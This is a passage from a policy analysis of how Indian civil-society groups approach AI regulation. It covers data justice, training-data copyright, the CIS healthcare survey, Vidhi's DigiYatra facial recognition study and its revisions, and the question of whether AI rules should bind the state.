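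His argument about liability is stronger. A scoring agency may have to explain a refusal that was partly based on reasons only the lender knows. Yet a rule for lenders alone would recreate the gap that the court had closed. Parliament could instead require the agency to explain the score and the lender to review the refusal. The Centre for Internet & Society submission also partly answers the question about sectors, suggesting that credit scoring and disease diagnosis could share a broad framework while regulators tested each for its own kind of error.

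### What individual rights cannot do

Even if the applicant gets everything the European rule offers, including a reviewer with time to think, the reviewer may still confirm the refusal because people in her district tend to repay late. The model learned that from her neighbours' data, and would have learned it whether or not she had agreed to share her own. Her neighbours had no reason to think about her when they gave consent. IT for Change's argument for data justice starts from this problem. Because models draw conclusions about groups, individual consent is not enough, and someone has to set rules for the group as well.

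IT for Change still sees a role for consent. Its *Submission on the Draft Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* asked for fuller notices so that people could agree freely and companies would collect less data. The group also wants collective rules on who controls data and who benefits from it. In comments on a draft of the United Nations' Pact for the Future, it endorsed a call by the UN's trade and development body to move from "private data contracts to social contracts". It asked for a UN working group to recommend binding global rules on data.

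Those comments accuse large companies of a "finders-keepers (il)logic". The companies take publicly available data for free, then keep others from using what they have gathered, even for research in the public interest. IT for Change proposes attaching conditions and end dates to public data. A city that shared its bus records, for example, could let a company use them only for transport planning, require it to return the cleaned-up data, and end the permission after three years.

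End dates are hard to apply to AI because deleting a dataset when a company's permission runs out doesn't undo the data's effect on a model already trained on it. The city would have to make the licence cover the model too, or accept that the company would benefit from the data permanently. Conditions also burden the people they are meant to help, since a small Indian company or a university can use an open dataset far more easily than one that requires a lawyer.

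The gains could return to a community as money, cheap access to the finished service, or tools for its public hospitals. But someone has to decide who belongs to the community and who speaks for it. In 2020 a government committee on non-personal data, whose members included Parminder Jeet Singh of IT for Change, proposed that communities exercise rights over data through trustees. The proposal never became law, and the DPDP Act protects only identifiable individuals.

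Traditional knowledge may be the easiest place to start collective licensing, because the community that holds it often exists already. A herbal remedy or a weaving pattern may have no known author, and any one member of the community could give it to a developer. Under a collective licence, a body representing all the holders would set the terms, collect payment and refuse some uses, such as imitations of sacred songs. The Biological Diversity Act, 2002 is a rough precedent, since it can require companies to share benefits when they use India's biological resources and related knowledge. Collective licensing would work less well for knowledge that several communities share or that has been in print for a century.

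### Trade secrets

IT for Change argues that trade secrecy should not block scrutiny, partly because communities cannot claim a share of anything if they don't know what a company used. In a joint submission to the UN human rights office with the Latin American group Derechos Digitales and others, IT for Change (2025) called for a right to information about AI systems, particularly high-risk ones, and suggested exploring public repositories of algorithms.

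Publishing the full workings of a commercial model could give away something valuable, and most people would learn very little from it. In its February 2025 judgment, the EU court required the credit agency to explain its reasoning intelligibly but not to hand over the algorithm. If the agency claimed a trade secret, a regulator or court would examine the material and weigh the competing interests. An Indian AI law could do the same. The Data Protection Board will have the power to demand documents, but only to find out whether someone has broken the DPDP Act.

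People can also file requests under the Right to Information Act, 2005, about systems that the government uses. SFLC.in objects that the DPDP Act has already narrowed that law by barring the release of personal information even when it would serve the public interest. This slightly overstates the change, because another section still lets officials release exempt information if the public interest outweighs the harm. But officials can now more easily justify withholding, for example, the names of people whom an algorithm has removed from a welfare scheme.

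### Who should pay for training data?

IT for Change wants developers to disclose their training data and return benefits to the communities that supplied it. The Centre for Internet & Society (CIS) is wary of using copyright law to require payment. In its response to the subcommittee's January 2025 report, CIS called the presumption that training on copyrighted works is infringement "premature and unfounded". Copyright owners have the exclusive right to copy and store their works, but CIS argued that training is a "non-expressive" use, meaning roughly that the developer extracts patterns and does not offer the work to readers. It also thought the subcommittee had read the exception for private or personal use, which includes research, too narrowly.

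"Premature" was fair in March 2025, when no Indian court had ruled on the question, but "unfounded" goes too far. Training normally involves copying whole works, and a company building a commercial product is not obviously making private or personal use of them. CIS itself urged the government to develop suitable exceptions if it wanted Indian foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on. New exceptions would be less necessary if training were already clearly lawful.

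The two positions conflict more over payment than over disclosure. EU law has a copyright exception for text and data mining, which copyright owners can opt out of, and it requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. India could do something similar. But under a broad exception, developers would owe nothing to newspapers or novelists, so the payment IT for Change wants would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a levy or the terms attached to public datasets. If Parliament required licences instead, the largest foreign companies could afford them more easily than an Indian university could. Copyright also leaves out much traditional knowledge and most facts about people, so an exception of the kind CIS wants would not settle who may use them.

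## What harms have the groups documented, and should the rules bind the state?

The five groups have done little original research on AI harms in India. CIS has surveyed hospitals and technology companies, and Vidhi has studied facial recognition at airports and in policing. Otherwise the groups mostly reason about what could go wrong or cite cases that others uncovered. This is partly because organisations that use AI often publish little about it, but the shortage of original research limits what the groups can prove.

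### AI in Indian healthcare

Between January and April 2024, the Centre for Internet & Society (CIS) surveyed people who use or build AI for healthcare. In their submission to MeitY, CIS researchers gave the sample as 150 medical professionals, 175 respondents from healthcare institutions and 175 from technology companies, but the caption under their chart lists 133, 162 and 171. The researchers do not explain the difference, which is too small to change the general picture. Perhaps 34 people skipped some questions.

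When CIS proposed audits of AI systems, it noted that 77% of the institutions and 64% of the companies reported privacy and security audits. This suggests that many of these organisations already know how to commission or carry out an audit, so a legal duty to audit AI systems would not be wholly new to them.

But a privacy and security audit examines things like who can open a patient's file and whether the hospital has encrypted it. A hospital could pass and still use a model that misses tuberculosis more often in women than in men. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare the model's answers with confirmed diagnoses for each group of patients. The survey's audit figures don't cover bias or clinical error.

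CIS also found that people in the sector often did not know what data developers were using, where they were building their models or which partnerships were involved. This is a good argument for compulsory disclosure, because a doctor cannot judge whether a tool suits her patients without knowing whose scans it was trained on, but it does not show that any patient was harmed.

### Facial recognition at the airport

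NITI Aayog paid for the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's study of facial recognition, *Responsible AI for All* (2024). The study's main example is DigiYatra, a voluntary scheme that lets air passengers show their faces at checkpoints instead of their documents.

A passenger registers on a phone app using Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, and a photograph of her face. The app stores a credential on her phone, and she shares it with the airport before her flight. Cameras at the terminal entrance, security and the boarding gate then compare her face with the photograph. Some airports also let passengers register on the day of travel, according to *DigiYatra Overview*, a presentation published by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. The airport is supposed to delete the facial data 24 hours after departure.

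DigiYatra uses one-to-one matching, which checks whether a traveller is the person she claims to be. Police often use one-to-many matching, in which software searches a gallery of faces for a suspect. This is more prone to error because the police cannot control the quality of the images and every extra face in the gallery adds another chance of a false match. DigiYatra is therefore a fairly easy test of whether the government can use facial recognition responsibly.

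Vidhi nevertheless wanted every government use of facial recognition to pass the test in the Supreme Court's 2017 *Puttaswamy* judgment, which recognised a fundamental right to privacy. Under that test, the state needs a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and must act proportionately. Vidhi also wanted written rules for two powers that DigiYatra's privacy guidelines give its operators, which are to share passenger data with any security agency and to change the deletion period for security reasons.

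Vidhi objected, on grounds of consent, to letting the head of a family register a spouse or dependent parent for DigiYatra. It wanted notices in English and at least one local language, and a separate opt-in before DigiYatra shared anyone's data with businesses such as taxi firms. It also wanted airports to keep manual checks permanently so that people without smartphones could still travel easily.

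Liability is harder to assign because several companies may build, train and run one system, and trade secrecy can stop a passenger from proving that the system is biased. Vidhi recommended public contracts that state each vendor's responsibility for errors and bias, an ombudsman for complaints, and compensation for people who lose money. Independent auditors would test the algorithm before launch and at intervals afterwards, and the government would publish error rates for different groups. Vidhi did not say how developers and deployers should divide the cost of a mistake.

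The study also recommended a strong law on personal data, but said the government could address transparency, accountability and bias through either a statute or codes of practice and self-regulation. It did not require binding rules for those risks even when the state is the user. The study is better evidence of Vidhi's institutional view than the signed articles by Jauhar and Perkin.

The study relies on policy documents and other people's research. It has no figures of its own on how often DigiYatra turns away a genuine passenger, so its findings concern risks rather than harms passengers have suffered.

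### Two versions of the same study

The 2024 study revised NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI for All* (2022), a draft for public comment. Several of the changes affect how far the rules would bind the government.

| Subject | November 2022 draft | April 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection law | Needed "at the earliest", with a regulator and penalties, and binding on state agencies, including the police | A statement that MeitY is working on a framework |
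| Liability | Not in the recommendation on accountability | A call to define liability for harm and its extent |
| Covert use | A warning that cameras can capture faces covertly | A reference only to capture from a distance |
| Standards on bias and error | An agency "must" be responsible for them | An agency "may" be responsible for them |
| Responsibility for the text | Vidhi as NITI Aayog's "Knowledge Partner" | Vidhi alone |

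The change on data protection matters most. It may simply reflect that Parliament passed the DPDP Act between the two versions, which made the call for a new bill out of date. But if that were the reason, Vidhi would probably have assessed the Act, especially its wide exemptions for the state. Instead, the 2024 version treats data protection law as still to come, and elsewhere says a "prospective" law should require explicit consent.

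Parts of the 2024 version were out of date. It lists DigiYatra as operating at only three airports, although ICAO lists Kolkata, Vijayawada and Pune as having joined in April 2023. Carelessness can explain the outdated passages, but not the deletion of the demand that the law bind the police. Neither version shows who deleted it.

### What government funding buys

Government funding gave Vidhi access that an outside critic would have struggled to get. The Ministry of Civil Aviation, which launched DigiYatra, commented on the 2022 draft, as did MeitY and the Ministry of Home Affairs, which oversees the Delhi Police. Two NITI Aayog employees also helped with the writing. NITI Aayog, the government's own think tank, published the recommendations under its name, which made officials more likely to read them.

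Before Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy won the commission, its researchers had studied the Delhi Police's use of facial recognition and warned that it might discriminate by religion. On a page about the project, Vidhi quotes Anna Roy, a senior adviser at NITI Aayog, who called its independent research on unregulated facial recognition "insightful" and gave it as a reason for the commission.

Government funding influenced what Vidhi studied and perhaps how the study was edited. Vidhi describes police use as more contentious, yet the government paid for a study of a voluntary airport service. The final version also dropped the sentence that would have troubled the police most. This does not prove that the client softened Vidhi's advice, but Vidhi's independent research deserves more weight than its commissioned work on whether rules should bind the police.

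### DigiYatra since the study

DigiYatra expanded to another 12 airports in June 2024, amid a dispute over whether it was voluntary. The India Forum's *Digi Yatra* (2024) cited reports that airport staff had coerced or misled passengers into joining. In July, Biometric Update's *Digi Yatra needs more individual control over data privacy, NITI Aayog argues* mentioned secret enrolments and alleged data breaches, and said the foundation running the scheme had been making changes.

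The government says participation is voluntary. The Ministry of Civil Aviation told Parliament that passengers could still use the manual process, and that an audit by CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, had found the system compliant with industry best practices. Vidhi had asked for a non-governmental audit, but CERT-In is part of MeitY. A security audit is also unlikely to reveal whether a guard at the terminal door steered passengers towards the camera.

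In November 2026 DigiYatra began trials for international travellers at seven airports, including Delhi and Mumbai, with a wider rollout planned for 2027, Hindustan Times' *Digi Yatra trials for international flyers begin at 7 airports* (2026) reported. Only Indians with electronic passports can take part, on certain Air India and IndiGo flights, and they must still go through immigration, according to Free Press Journal's *Digi Yatra Begins International Passenger Trials At 7 Indian Airports* (2026).

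Once the DPDP Act's main duties take effect, the DigiYatra Foundation, a non-profit company, will probably have to follow the ordinary rules on notice and consent. A security agency that receives a passenger's photograph from the foundation may be exempt.

### Workers managed by an app

For drivers and delivery workers, an app often does much of a manager's job. It assigns orders, sets pay, collects ratings and may lock a worker out of her account. IT for Change wants regular assessments of how such systems affect people, with workers taking part.

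Workers can see problems that an outside auditor may miss. For example, a company might report that its software offers orders equally to men and women, while women know that if they refuse late-night trips, their ratings fall and they lose better-paid work the following week. An assessment before launch would probably miss this because companies keep adjusting their pay and ranking rules, so regular checks after launch matter as much as the first assessment.

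Participation is difficult because platform workers are scattered and often have no union, and a worker who criticises the app in front of the company may fear losing her account. An assessment would need representatives the company did not choose and access to data on pay and suspensions.

The state of Karnataka, where IT for Change is based, has already replaced voluntary promises with law on part of this. Its 2025 act on platform workers requires companies to tell these workers about automated systems that affect their working conditions. That helps a driver understand how she is treated, while the assessments IT for Change wants would show whether the company treats whole groups of drivers badly.

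### Public services that go digital first

The January 2025 report included "digital by design governance" among its principles. Centre for Internet & Society researchers replied that the OECD principles the subcommittee drew on came from countries with better internet access and higher literacy. They warned that putting digital services first in India could exclude people on a large scale.

Their example was a programme in Andhra Pradesh that kept land records on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that is hard to alter. They cited Kshetri (2021), who found that the programme had some success but weakened local institutions and excluded marginalised people. If a village office closes or loses its authority, a farmer with no internet connection has nowhere to correct a mistake in her land record. The system may be working as designed, so officials might never report her case as an AI incident.

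Automated screening can exclude people more directly. *Auditing AI*, from the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank outside the five groups, describes how Telangana used machine learning on welfare applications and cancelled 100,000 ration cards, which entitle families to subsidised food. It calls the cards fraudulent, yet cites the case as an example of the problems faulty models can cause. A family whose card was cancelled would need to contest the claim of fraud. In 2022, in a case about a much larger set of cancelled cards, the Supreme Court told Telangana to check in the field whether the families were eligible.

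### The argument for binding the state

The first argument for applying the rules to the government is how much it uses AI. *India* (2026), a guide from Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government, reports that Delhi's police enhance unclear camera footage and match the faces against driving licence records and voter rolls. The city is also connecting 25,000 cameras to an AI surveillance network, and the Ministry of Law and Justice has confirmed that police use AI to predict crime.

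When police search photographs that people gave the government in order to drive or vote, they use them for a purpose those people did not agree to. Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy calls this "purpose creep". It can harm people who never enrolled in any facial recognition scheme, because the software may mistake someone else for them. People who distrust the software used by their police force or ration office cannot switch to another, as a bank's customers can.

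Four of the groups have argued in some form that rules on AI should bind the state. Access Now (2025) wanted compulsory disclosure by government bodies. CIS praised the subcommittee for extending transparency to the government, including law enforcement, and pointed out that a public body can supply the data, build the system and use it. In a 2022 draft, Vidhi wanted data law to bind the police, and IT for Change wants a public register of algorithms.

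SFLC.in has fought state surveillance mainly in court. Since 2020 it has been a petitioner in a Delhi High Court case against three government programmes that intercept communications, link official databases and scan internet traffic. The case concerns surveillance in general, so it is weaker evidence of what SFLC.in would put in an AI law.

The groups offer less evidence on how often these systems fail. Access Now's submission contains no Indian example of a government AI system going wrong. A more recent overview by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2026), which is not one of the five groups, lists state surveillance and exclusion from public services among AI's dangers for Indian minorities.

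### A public register, and the case for exemptions

IT for Change's register would publicly list the algorithms the government uses. An entry for a welfare system might include the department, the supplier, the data the software uses, what it decides and how to appeal. A family that lost its ration card could then at least learn that software was involved in the decision.

The idea has been widely tried abroad. OECD's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024), which IT for Change cites, counted 83 such registers around the world. The count shows that governments can publish this information, but not whether people use it or whether the systems improve. A department that fears criticism may also describe its software vaguely or leave it out of the register. India would need a duty to register, and someone with the power to check the entries.

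The state has serious arguments for exemptions. India has very few police officers for its population, and software can search footage far faster than they can. A detailed register could also help suspects avoid cameras or fool the software. Even the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy accepted that the government might have to keep urgent surveillance secret during a security threat. The government can also argue that the Constitution already binds it, because anyone whose fundamental rights it violates can go to a High Court.

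The last argument is weak in practice, because people cannot challenge a system they don't know about. The security argument justifies hiding some details, such as where the cameras are, but not failing to test police software for false matches or withholding the results from an independent auditor. It also has no obvious bearing on ration cards or pensions. The EU's AI Act takes a middle course by requiring police to register many high-risk systems in a section of the database that regulators can see but the public cannot.

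India's own advisers once proposed requiring more of the state than of companies. According to a news article reposted by SFIT Library (2025), the January 2025 report proposed an incident database to which only public bodies would at first have had to report. The database would have covered discriminatory results and privacy violations as well as technical failures.
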